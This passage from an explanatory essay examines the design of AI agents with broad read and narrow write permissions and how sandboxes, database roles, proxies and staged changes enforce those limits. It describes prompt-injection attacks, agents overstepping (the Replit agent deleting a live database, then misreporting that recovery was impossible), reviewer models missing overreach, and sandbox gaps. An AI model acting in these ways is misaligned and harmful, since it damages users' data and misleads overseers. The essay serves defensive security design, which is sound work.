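# Giving AI Agents Broad Read Access and Narrow Write Access

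## The proposal and the four premises behind it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools repeatedly and choosing each call itself. A common way to set an agent's permissions is to let it read almost everything and change very little. Read access is permission to obtain information from a resource such as a file, a database or a website. Write access is permission to change a resource, send a message, or start a process that does either. How broad or narrow either permission is depends on how many resources and operations it covers, compared with what the task needs.

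Suppose a company's nightly billing job, which calculates what each customer owes and issues the invoices, has stopped halfway three nights in a row. An engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent may read all of the company's code, logs and support tickets. It may write only to one folder, where it keeps notes and test scripts, and to one draft report, which the engineer will read in the morning.

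The model only produces text. When it needs something from outside, it writes a tool call, which contains the name of an operation and the details it requires, for instance a search of last night's log for error messages. The harness, which is the software around the model, checks the call against its permission rules, carries it out or refuses it, and returns the result as more text. The model then picks the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents by this same loop. In the billing case, the log might show that the job stops at a customer record with no currency. A ticket might show that the sales team imported a batch of customers from another firm last week, and the import script's code might show that it leaves the currency field blank.

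Some of the agent's calls start programs, such as a test script in its folder, and a running program can attempt things that the harness doesn't detect. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what the program can read, write and connect to. The material the agent reads also carries risks. The code includes a configuration file with the password that the billing job uses to log in to the customer database. Passwords, keys and access tokens are credentials, which a system accepts as proof that the holder is allowed access. Strangers wrote many of the tickets, and one of them could have planted instructions for any agent that reads the ticket. Prompt injection occurs when the agent follows such instructions.

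### Four combinations of access

The billing agent has broad reading and narrow writing. The other combinations are just as familiar from ordinary work.

| | Narrow writing | Broad writing |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | An auditor opens every ledger in the firm and writes one report | A system administrator can open and alter every account |
| Narrow reading | A shop assistant looks up one price and records one sale | A postman can put something into every letterbox on his round and see inside none |

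Agents fall into all four cells. One that posts a comment on a single page needs only the shop assistant's permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes hypothetical cases of broad write access. In one, a company lets an agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider slips a request to clean up the firewall logs into an ordinary patching request, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In another, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments.

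### The argument

Laid out in steps, the case for giving an agent the auditor's permissions runs as follows.

1. Changes do most of the damage that agents do.
2. Reading changes nothing.
3. Exploratory work, in which each thing read shows what to read next, needs wide reading.
4. Software outside the model can hold the agent to narrow writing.
5. So broad reading with narrow writing gives most of the benefit of an agent at little risk.

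Practitioners tend to hold a shorter version of the proposal. *The Read-Only Tool*, an undated page of design advice, recommends separating reading from writing tool by tool. On this view, agents can then explore safely, and their reading needs only the lowest tier of oversight unless the data is sensitive.

Published experience tends to support the claim that changes do most of the damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites incidents from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. Agents deleted branches (separate lines of development) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, attempted to run migrations, which restructure data, on a live database, and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that made unapproved changes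 in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* addresses the same concern by advising developers to rate each tool's risk by whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it requires and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then trigger a pause for further checks or a referral to a human.

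These examples come without frequencies, so they support the claim that changes cause damage better than the claim that changes cause most of it. The uploaded token is also an awkward example. Uploading counts as writing, but the danger was disclosure, which was possible only because the agent could read the token.

For this argument, reading changes nothing if it leaves the log and the source file as they were. Anthropic relies on this in its coding agent, Claude Code. In automatic mode, file reads, text searches and code navigation run without review because those tools cannot modify anything. Shell commands and web fetches go to a second model for approval, even though fetching a web page is reading in the everyday sense. Manual mode starts with read-only permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation, but Willison (2026) notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that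 automatic mode became the default on most plans on 14 August 2026. Every read does change the text from which the model works out its next step. That is why an agent is allowed to read at all, and it is also what makes prompt injection possible.

An agent needs broad read access when no one can tell in advance which records its task will require. OpenAI compares a conventional rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist, and an agent on the same job to a seasoned investigator. A developer can work out beforehand which records a checklist will need. Christodorescu and colleagues show that permissions are similarly easy to set when an agent's task is fixed. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, so the agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. An engineer can't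 work out the right permissions this way from a request like "Find out why the billing job fails." If the engineer had granted access only to the billing code and its log, the agent would have found the blank currency field but not the import that caused it.

The argument depends on enforcement happening outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard refuses unauthorised requests 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining one per cent. In a correctly configured sandbox, the operating system blocks every attempt to write to a file outside the permitted folder, whatever text led the model to try. The second model that reviews actions in Claude Code, by contrast, is a probabilistic guard, and in Anthropic's own test it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

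The premise is strongest when what the agent can write to has clear boundaries, as a folder does. It is weaker for an agent that operates websites through clicks and keystrokes, because a click may open a page or submit a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues think it makes no sense to write rules at the level of clicks, and describe a system that applies them to the messages between browser and website.

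Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that an agent which changes nothing outside its folder can do little harm. But harm doesn't require changes to the company's own systems. A secret, meaning any information whose disclosure does harm, can leak without any file changing, and what an agent learns on one night can help with an attack on another. *The Read-Only Tool* partly addresses this with its exception for sensitive data. In the billing example, though, the exception covers much of what the rule would let the agent read, because code, logs and tickets at most companies are full of customer details and stray passwords.

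The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies reject the proposal's broad read access. They advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their examples of excessive permission include one that involves only reading, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They would also confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might well rule out the billing investigation.

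### Least privilege, kept for writing and relaxed for reading

The agencies' advice is based on the much older principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a permission.

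The billing agent's write access follows the principle almost exactly. Its job is to explain the failure, so it needs a place to keep notes and a place to put the explanation. Its read access does not follow the principle, because the agent is allowed to open all of the company's code, most of which has nothing to do with the failure.

Saltzer and Schroeder made no such exception for reading. They wrote about protecting information from unauthorised use as well as unauthorised modification, and they gave the military rule of "need to know", which restricts who may read what, as an example of least privilege.

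If not knowing beforehand what a task requires justified broad read access, it would also justify broad write access. A defender of the proposal can argue that least privilege means the access a job requires, and that because nobody can specify this beforehand in exploratory work, a broad grant is the smallest one sure to suffice. But if the engineer had asked the agent to repair the billing job, nobody would have known beforehand which file needed the repair, so the same argument would have supported broad write access. Defenders treat the two cases differently because they believe that unnecessary reading does little harm and unnecessary writing does a lot. Relaxing least privilege for reading therefore depends heavily on the premise that reading changes nothing, and on the assumption that widening the agent's access step by step during the task would have more drawbacks than benefits.

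Another idea in the same paper, confinement, fits the proposal better. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as allowing a borrowed program to have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Someone who lets the billing agent read all the company's files but restricts its writing is attempting confinement. This works only if the restriction covers every way of releasing information, and a rule against altering files may not.

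### Three sources of harm

The risk of a permission depends partly on why the agent would misuse it. Anthropic distinguishes an overeager agent, which understands the user's goal and takes liberties in pursuing it, from one that makes an honest mistake about what it is acting on. When setting permissions, both can be treated as honest mistakes, since the agent is serving its user and nobody is attacking. The other sources of harm are an outsider who hijacks the agent by prompt injection and a model that pursues an aim its users did not give it.

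Honest mistakes can look reasonable at the time. One user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on a shared cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have been somebody else's, and tried to delete it. With broad write access, the billing agent could make a similar mistake by rerunning the billing job to watch it fail and sending half the customers a second invoice. Narrow write access prevents that, but the agent could still put the wrong cause in the draft report, and the engineer may act on it. The gym assistant also made an honest mistake, because it was trying to get the result the user had requested. The Australian Signals Directorate classifies that case as goal misalignment because the assistant's means conflicted with what the user intended.

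In prompt injection, an attacker gets the agent to work for them instead of its user. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes the attack as untrusted text that attempts to override the AI's instructions, sometimes to extract private data. It works because the user's request and the contents of a ticket both reach the model as text, with no reliable marker of who wrote which. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which the attacker sent a message containing hidden instructions. When the recipient asked for a summary, the assistant followed the instructions and searched for sensitive information. The attacker didn't have access to the recipient's files, but the assistant did. Security engineers call a program whose access is misused in this way a confused deputy.

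The harness also cannot strip out every instruction the agent comes across. An agent summarising one issue may find that it depends on another, and rightly read both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task, but present agents have poor means of establishing an instruction's origin. Broad read access makes the problem worse because it exposes the agent to more text by strangers and gives anyone who takes control of it access to more information.

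A model with an aim of its own could misuse its access without an outsider's involvement. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. But two months later the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote that some AI systems had already shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or behave differently under evaluation. Neither Anthropic nor the Directorate and its partners said how often any of this happens in ordinary use. On the billing job, such a model could deliver a good report and also read the database password without using it that night.

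Anthropic observes that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That holds if the block never fails, but the cause matters a good deal if it occasionally does. An agent making honest mistakes runs into the weak spot only by chance, whereas an outsider can keep filing tickets until one works. A capable model with its own aim might find the weak spot by reading the permission rules, which many companies keep in the same repository as the rest of their code.

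## Why exploratory work needs wide reading

The billing investigation shows how one document leads to the next in exploratory work. It might go like this.

1. The agent opens last night's billing log. The job stopped at customer 48213, whose record has no currency.
2. The error message points to a line in the billing code, so the agent reads that. The job takes the currency from each customer's record and has no fallback for a blank field. Nobody has edited the code for months, so the trouble probably lies in the record.
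3. The agent searches the customer database's log for number 48213. The record appeared last week along with 311 others, and the log entry gives a ticket number.
4. In the ticket, the sales team asks for an import of another firm's customers. The ticket names the script that carried it out.
5. The agent reads the script, which the sales team keeps with its own code. It leaves the currency blank, and a comment explains that the other firm billed everyone in one currency and had no such field.

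An engineer who had to list the documents beforehand would probably have named only the billing log and the billing code, and the search would have ended at the second step. The engineer would have filled in the one missing currency, and the job would have stopped the following night at the next imported customer. If the engineer had also listed the database's log, the agent would have found a ticket number but couldn't have opened the ticket. The sales team is first mentioned in that ticket, so the original request gave no one a reason to list the team's scripts.

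An agent doing exploratory work will open very few documents, perhaps five, but it must be free to open any document because which ones it needs becomes clear only in hindsight.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues instead for setting an agent's permissions for each task. It says companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions from the task, the agent's role and company policy. This could work for a fixed task, such as commenting on one numbered issue, but no analysis of the billing request would show that the agent needs to read a script in the sales team's code.

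Another way to find out what access a task needs is to remove a permission and run the task again. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for rules in code repositories that ask agents for extra access, such as permission to upload a file while tidying up code. If the task still passes its tests without the permission, the rule is suspicious. This method would show that the agent needed the sales team's script for the billing fault, but only after somebody had solved the case, and next month's fault might require reading something else.

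The agent could also ask for each permission when it needs it. This already happens fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 12 per cent of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. In an overnight investigation, each such request could halt work for the rest of the night.

### How much of an agent's work is reading

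*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) sorts the actions in 143,209 runs of coding agents on tasks from real software projects. On 110 of these tasks, it compares effort settings for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. At the lowest setting, the agent took 31.3 actions on average, of which 14.4 explored, searched or read the code and 5.4 changed files. At the highest, it took 54.4 actions, of which 27.1 explored, searched or read the code and 8.3 changed files. Even on tasks that called for a repair, then, about half the actions were exploration or reading, as were more than half of the extra actions at the highest setting. These shares are approximate, because the sorting rules matched the consensus of six language models on only 82 per cent of a sample of 500 actions.

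Reading makes up an even larger share of the text a model processes. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this share in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Its agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. Reading accounted for 76.1 per cent of the tokens, running programs for 12.1 per cent and editing for 11.8 per cent. Counting tokens favours reading, since a file usually contains far more text than a change to it.

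The gap between reading and writing looks smaller in everyday use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected about two million tool calls from developers who publish their session logs. Of these calls, 23 per cent plainly read or searched files and 16 per cent plainly edited or created them. Most of the rest were shell commands, which can do either. One of the study's categories combines commands that display a file with commands that delete one, so the true shares of reading and writing could both be a good deal higher. The data on what developers asked for are clearer. The most common specific request, at 18.2 per cent, was to explain existing code or behaviour, while 12.1 per cent of requests were for new code. These developers are volunteers and early adopters, and may not be typical.

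Anthropic had Claude assess a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Edits that somebody can undo counted as reversible, so this figure doesn't measure how much agents write. Claude also judged each call separately, and some of the calls probably came from tests. Still, if irreversible actions are this rare, requiring a human to check them first should interrupt little of the work.

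The same study offers less support for the idea that reading is safer than writing. Claude also rated the risk of groups of similar calls from 1 to 10, and retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications.

### How widely agents read, and how little they change

An agent can read a lot without reading many different files. In the test runs that *SWE-Trail* (2026) analysed, 44 to 48 per cent of file reads were of files the agent had already opened.

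In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems it solved, and no more than three in 88 per cent. For most of these problems, narrow read access would have been enough, provided that somebody knew which files to include. The model may sometimes have known already, as Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models named the faulty file in up to 76 per cent of cases without seeing how the project was laid out. An investigation inside a company is unlikely to be that easy.

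Li and colleagues made the answer less obvious by altering the projects without changing what the programs did. They moved fixed values into separate files, routed references through chains of intermediate files, renamed the file that needed repair and placed lookalikes near it. Although the faults were the same, the average number of files opened across eight models rose from 4.77 to 13.24, and the share of problems solved fell from 66.8 to 49.8 per cent. How widely an agent reads therefore depends partly on how the material is organised, which the person granting access may know little about. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) likewise treats the number of files, the depth of the folders and the number of files with the same name as possible sources of difficulty, because an agent must find the relevant code before it can repair it.

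The change an agent makes after exploring is usually small. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined a random sample of 790 commits, or saved sets of changes, that Claude Code made in public projects. The median commit modified one file and the mean was 3.7 files, though one commit modified 138.

Other kinds of exploratory work have a similar shape.

| Work | What the agent reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
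| Fault diagnosis | Logs, measurements, code and tickets, often from several teams | An explanation, and perhaps a small repair |
| Code comprehension | A piece of code, then whatever it uses and whatever uses it | An answer |
| Data analysis | Tables, notes on how people collected the data, and earlier calculations | A figure or a chart |
| Literature research | Papers, then the papers they cite | A summary |

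A code comprehension task may require no changes at all. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that how much an agent read, searched and analysed predicted its accuracy better than how much it edited. This is a correlation, so it doesn't mean that making an agent read more would make it more accurate.

The measurements above all come from software, but data analysis and literature research seem to run into the same difficulty. An analyst who sees that sales fell in March might check the returns, then the price list, and then discover that one region had started recording its orders differently. Nobody would have listed that region's bookkeeping notes at the start as something the analyst would need. The reading can also cover many people as well as many sources, since a single average may draw on every row of a customer table. In that case, narrower access is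 sometimes enough, because a tool that returns only totals can answer many questions without showing the agent any individual's record. Literature research mostly uses published papers, so broad access reveals few secrets, but strangers wrote nearly everything the agent reads.

### When more material makes the agent worse

Irrelevant material can lower an agent's accuracy, and fault diagnosis involves a lot of it. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) describes RCLAgent, a system that looks for faults in software made up of many small services. Most of the available measurements stay normal during a fault, so RCLAgent uses a tool that passes on only those with statistically significant deviations. A separate tool handles the logs, because giving an agent raw logs would be inefficient and might obscure the useful evidence.

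*KRCA* (2026) tested a related idea by removing parts of its own diagnostic system. Its agents normally receive a graph of likely causes and effects among the measurements. When they received the abnormal measurements without the graph, they made more things up and found the cause less often. *LogSage* (2025) studied failures in automated software builds and tests, using the older model GPT-4o. Filtering out irrelevant log lines made the diagnosis more precise, and adding back the lines around the important ones improved it slightly further.

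A diagnostic system can miss the cause of a fault by looking in too few places. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tested one such system, RCLAgent, on 70 faults with known causes. RCLAgent starts from a single trace, the record of one request's path through the services, and chooses the request that took longest compared with normal. In many cases the faulty component was a machine, and machines don't produce traces. The chosen request was also often unrelated to the cause. RCLAgent identified the faulty component in only 14 of the 70 cases, even when the scoring accepted the wrong running copy of the right service.

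The form of the material matters too. In *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026), success rates fell by 13.6 to 34.1 percentage points when agents received pictures of a project's structure instead of its text. The agents tried to make up for the missing text by asking for more pictures, with up to 95 per cent more calls.

Wang and colleagues tested filtering. Before reading a file, their agent can write a question, such as how the program handles authentication. A small separate model then scores each line and passes the relevant ones to the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, this reduced token use by 23 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 38 per cent with Zhipu's GLM 4.6. With filtering, the agent solved 360 of 500 problems instead of 353 with Claude, and 283 instead of 277 with GLM. Gains this small could easily be chance, but they make it unlikely that the agent lost much by seeing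 less. Results were mixed on questions about code, where GLM's answers became slightly worse for two of three projects.

These experiments are a good argument against putting everything in the model's context, but a much weaker one for narrow read permissions. The filter in *SWE-Pruner* has to read the whole file to decide which lines matter, while someone setting permissions in advance would have to choose without having read anything.

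Li and colleagues found that agents did much better with an overview of the project. In one test, the agent had to restore a missing link in a chain of references between files. GPT-5 succeeded in 11 per cent of cases unaided and in 82 per cent when given a short description of how the altered project fitted together. The description also explained the alterations, which accounts for part of the improvement. But all four models tested also did better when they had to explore first, write their own overview to a file and then work from it. The billing agent could do the same with its notes folder.

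### Access that nobody approved

Companies already seem to give agents more access than they intend to. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports on a May and June 2026 survey by 1Password of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. Agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. At about four in ten organisations, they reached data they had no approval to access, and 71 per cent of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information. Among developers who use agents, 33 per cent said their company had suffered a breach or security incident linked to excessive permissions for software accounts.

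1Password paid for the survey and has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells password management software and is building a system that issues credentials to agents and records who authorised them. The figures also depend on what employees knew about their agents' access, which may not have been much.

Even if the figure of twice the approved data is right, it is hard to interpret because the survey doesn't separate the possible causes. Some of the excess is surely carelessness, such as a login with far more access than the task required. Some could be the billing problem again, where someone approved what the task seemed to need and the agent turned out to need more. In one case from the survey, wide reading did harm even though the agent changed nothing. An IT manager said an agent with overly broad permissions had taken data from the wrong system, which led to inaccurate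 reports that took a while to trace.

Okta, which sells software for controlling logins and permissions, argues that an agent restricted to one system is "safe but useless". It says that agents with access to more services can do more and are also easier to exploit, and supports this with 10,000 simulated attack runs, but doesn't explain how it conducted them. "Useless" is too strong, because an agent that could read only the billing log and code would still have spared the engineer the first two steps. But it would have missed the cause, which the engineer had asked for.

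### Where reading is not enough

Some questions can only be settled by running code. If the billing agent suspects that a blank currency stops the job, it needs to run the job on a customer without a currency and see whether it fails. The agent needs a copy of the billing code, somewhere to write the test, and an invented customer, so that no real customer receives an invoice. Tests also ordinarily leave temporary files and output. Without any write access, the agent would have to guess, so its folder is for test scripts as well as notes.

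Agents run such trials regularly. In the Claude Opus 4.8 runs that Badertdinov and Golubev compared, the agent ran tests about five times per task. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) separates this temporary work from lasting changes by sorting 80,207 pieces of writing by agents according to whether they went into the project, a scratch folder, another place on the disk or a throwaway probe. It then links each lasting change in the code to the probes that preceded it in the same session. Without this distinction, counting everything an agent writes would exaggerate how much of the project the agent needs permission to change.

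Other tasks require more writing. *ProgramBench* (2026) gives agents a working program that they can run and has them rebuild it from scratch. For four leading models, writing code took up 37.5 to 48.7 per cent of turns, more than any other activity. Narrow write access still suits this task because everything the agent writes can go into one new folder.

Narrow write access suits a task less well when the changes have to go into several existing projects. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 171 such tasks in *CrossSWE*. In one, a login program merged several cookies (small pieces of data that keep a user signed in) into a single header, and users could no longer sign in properly. The repair required matching changes to the login program and to the program that passes on its responses. Chen and colleagues kept a task only if the repair failed when any project's changes were left out.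 In 56.1 per cent of the tasks, the original developers had modified more than ten files.

The best model in the test, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5 per cent of the tasks when it had to change both projects, and 64.6 per cent when it could see both but had to change only one. It also needed fewer steps when changing only one, averaging 18.5 instead of 32.9. Since the agent could read the same material in both versions, the extra difficulty came from making compatible changes to both projects.

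With the billing agent's permissions, an agent could work out what both projects needed and describe it in a report, but a person would then have to edit a dozen files. If the agent's folder contained copies of both projects, it could make the edits there and submit them as one proposal. A person would still have to check the proposal before accepting it, and it could be long. In two-thirds of the *CrossSWE* tasks, the developers' own solution changed more than 200 lines.

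## What narrow write access prevents and how it is enforced

The best-known destructive incident involving a coding agent occurred in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming projects, deleted an application's live database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building the application with the agent and had told it to change nothing without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin eventually recovered the data, although the agent had told him that this was impossible.

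Lemkin's instruction reached the agent as text, and nothing in the database enforced it. If the agent had used an account with read-only access to the live database, the database would have rejected the deletion. Masad's repair would also have prevented the deletion, since an agent with access only to a development copy cannot reach the live data.

Lemkin's case is good evidence that changes made by agents do serious damage that narrow write access would prevent. The argument for the proposal doesn't depend on changes causing most of the damage, as long as little damage remains once write access is narrow. Changes probably cause a smaller share of the damage than public incidents suggest, because a company notices a missing database within minutes but may never discover that a secret leaked.

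An agent with no access to sensitive information can still do harm by writing. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on software projects. GitHub's engineers kept secrets away from the agent but still expected that a hijacked agent could overwhelm maintainers with pointless proposals or post objectionable links.

### Targets, operations and contents

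Narrow write access can limit which things an agent may change, what it may do to them, and what the changes may contain. The billing agent may change only one folder and one draft report, and it may create and edit but not send. A limit on contents might keep customers' personal details out of the report.

Limiting an agent's write access in only one way leaves large gaps. An agent allowed only to add comments could add one to every ticket in the company. An agent allowed to change only one ticket could still delete it. Even an agent allowed to post exactly one comment on the right ticket could include a customer's home address.

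GitHub lets developers combine these limits in an automated workflow. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent with permission to close issues can by default close only one per run, and only the issue that triggered the workflow. Developers can also require the issue to have a certain label or title prefix.

What an agent writes is the hardest part of write access to limit. Software can remove links and detect text in the usual format of an access token, but it can't verify a claim such as "a blank currency field stopped the billing job."

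| Mechanism | Targets | Operations | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable folder | Folders and files | Creating, editing and deleting usually go together | No limit |
| Database role | Tables, sometimes columns or rows | Adding, changing and deleting are separate | Only the database's own rules, such as a ban on negative prices |
| Limited token | One project, account or type of record | Whatever the issuing service distinguishes | No limit, unless a proxy inspects each request |
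| Staged change | Whatever the applying process accepts | Type and number | Automatic filters, and often a person |

### Four mechanisms outside the model

In each of these mechanisms, software other than the model decides whether a change happens. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the principle as separating the actions a model proposes from those its host authorises.

**Writable folders.** A program can change a file only through the operating system. On a Mac, a built-in framework called Seatbelt checks each attempted change against a list of permitted folders. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts the program with its own view of the file system, in which everything outside those folders is read-only. Any program that the restricted program starts inherits the same limits. If the billing agent's test script starts a copy of the billing program, and that copy tries to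 update a live settings file, the attempt fails even though neither the model nor the harness predicted it.

GitHub's engineers built something close to the proposal. They make the whole file system of the agent's virtual machine available as read-only, then cover selected paths with empty folders to hide their contents from the agent. They allow such wide reading because coding work needs compilers, scripts and much else that would be laborious to copy in piece by piece.

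The agent can change or delete anything inside the writable folder. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, therefore checks whether the folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting the agent write in version-controlled folders and giving it read-only access to others.

**Database roles.** A database server stores accounts, called roles, and the permissions of each. An administrator could give the billing agent a role that can read every table and add rows to a single table of notes. When the agent submits a statement, the server checks whether the role permits everything the statement would do, then runs it or returns an error. A role can therefore let the agent add rows without letting it delete them, whereas write access to a folder usually allows both adding and deleting files. The protection is lost if the agent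 logs in with a more powerful role, such as the one whose password is in the billing job's configuration file. Some statements that appear only to read data also change it, so the administrator has to withhold permission for those too.

**Limited tokens.** Many online services can issue access tokens with restricted permissions. On GitHub, an automated job declares which types of resources it needs to read and which it needs to write. These permissions are fairly coarse, so a job that only needs to comment on an issue also gets permission to create and modify issues.

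A proxy, meaning a program that relays requests, can further restrict how a token is used. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy, which the web version of Claude Code uses to send changes to GitHub. The agent's side holds only a credential made for the proxy. The proxy checks that credential and the contents of the request, such as whether the changes are going to the branch the user chose. If the checks pass, it attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Because the agent never holds the real token, a hijacked agent can't take it and use it elsewhere.

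On a user's own computer, Claude Code can hide a token from commands without limiting what the token permits. Commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real token in requests to approved sites. The site then accepts any request the real token authorises, including deletions.

**Staged changes.** An agent can also propose a change for another process to make. Programmers already do this with pull requests, which let others inspect and discuss proposed changes before they are merged into a project. GitHub Agentic Workflows extends this approach to comments, labels and other updates through a feature it calls "safe outputs".

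1. The agent runs with permission to read the project but not to change it.
2. When it wants to post a comment or propose a repair, it calls a tool that stores the request without carrying it out.
3. After the agent has finished, a separate job examines its output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes.
4. Fixed rules filter out operations that the workflow's author didn't permit, enforce the limits on number, and remove unwanted content such as links.
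5. Another job, which does have write permission, carries out whatever is left.

The agent has no write permission while it reads text by strangers, and any writes happen after it has stopped. GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the project. It can still propose a bad change that passes the filters, but the default limits allow only one new issue, one pull request and one comment per run.

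Staging would let the billing agent both diagnose the problem and submit a fix for the sales team's import script as a pull request. The customers' records would not change until somebody merged the fix and ran the script. This protection depends on how carefully the reviewer reads each proposal, and an engineer who has already approved forty good ones may not read the next very closely.

### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

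Both coding agents come with a sandbox that gives them broad read access and narrow write access, but in Claude Code the user has to turn it on. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from May to July 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On, in the default permissions mode |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, folders the user adds and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
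| What commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | Apparently most of the computer |
| Network | Each new site needs approval | Off |
| When the sandbox can't do its job | Runs commands without it | Refuses commands whose limits it can't enforce |

Claude Code's sandbox has allowed broad read access by default since at least November 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation from that month, commands could read the entire computer except certain denied folders, and could write to the working folder and its subfolders. The default read access hasn't changed since then, though write access has expanded slightly. Commands can still read files containing credentials unless the user lists those files, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Users who want to limit reading can now turn on a setting that blocks it in their home directory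 and other places that hold personal files.

What Codex can read by default is less clear. OpenAI gives a sample configuration that stops the agent from reading outside its workspace, which suggests that it otherwise can.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow the harness's permission rules. External tool servers on the same machine also run outside it, with the user's full access. Denying sandboxed commands access to a file therefore doesn't stop the agent from opening it with the file-reading tool. To close this gap, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

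Some programs don't work inside the sandbox, so Claude Code also lets the model retry a failed command outside it. In manual mode, the user must approve the retry. In automatic mode, a second model decides, and it sometimes approves a command that oversteps. If the user has already approved that type of command in general, the retry runs without a prompt. An organisation that relies on the sandbox needs both the strict setting, which removes the retry, and the setting that stops Claude Code from starting when the sandbox isn't available, as on native Windows.

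Databases are one reason people make exceptions to a sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running database scripts outside the sandbox, with a permission prompt each time. A script run this way has the user's full access, and if it is in the working folder, the agent can edit it before it runs. Protecting the data then depends on the database role.

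According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default mode and asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond it. A newer system, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as still in beta, lets users write named profiles that mark each path as readable, writable or denied. When two rules conflict, the more specific one applies. A profile can make a project writable, keep its settings folder read-only, and block access to any file that usually holds passwords. But if any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older sandbox setting, Codex generally uses that instead of the profile, so a user may think limits are in force when they aren't. As in Claude Code, the profiles apply to local commands, while other rules cover external tool servers, app connections and browser control.

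### Fewer prompts

Without a sandbox, the usual safeguard is to ask the user before each change. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. It argued that constant prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without paying much attention, so asking more often can make the work less safe.

The figure counts interruptions, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured them or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Still, fewer prompts help with work that runs overnight, and most of the prompts that disappear are about changes the sandbox already confines. In Claude Code's "auto-allow" setting, a sandboxed command can edit files in the working folder without a permission prompt, even in manual mode, where the same edit made with the built-in editing tool would require one.

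### Agents that choose more power than they need

Broad write access would be less risky if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they do, without an attacker involved.

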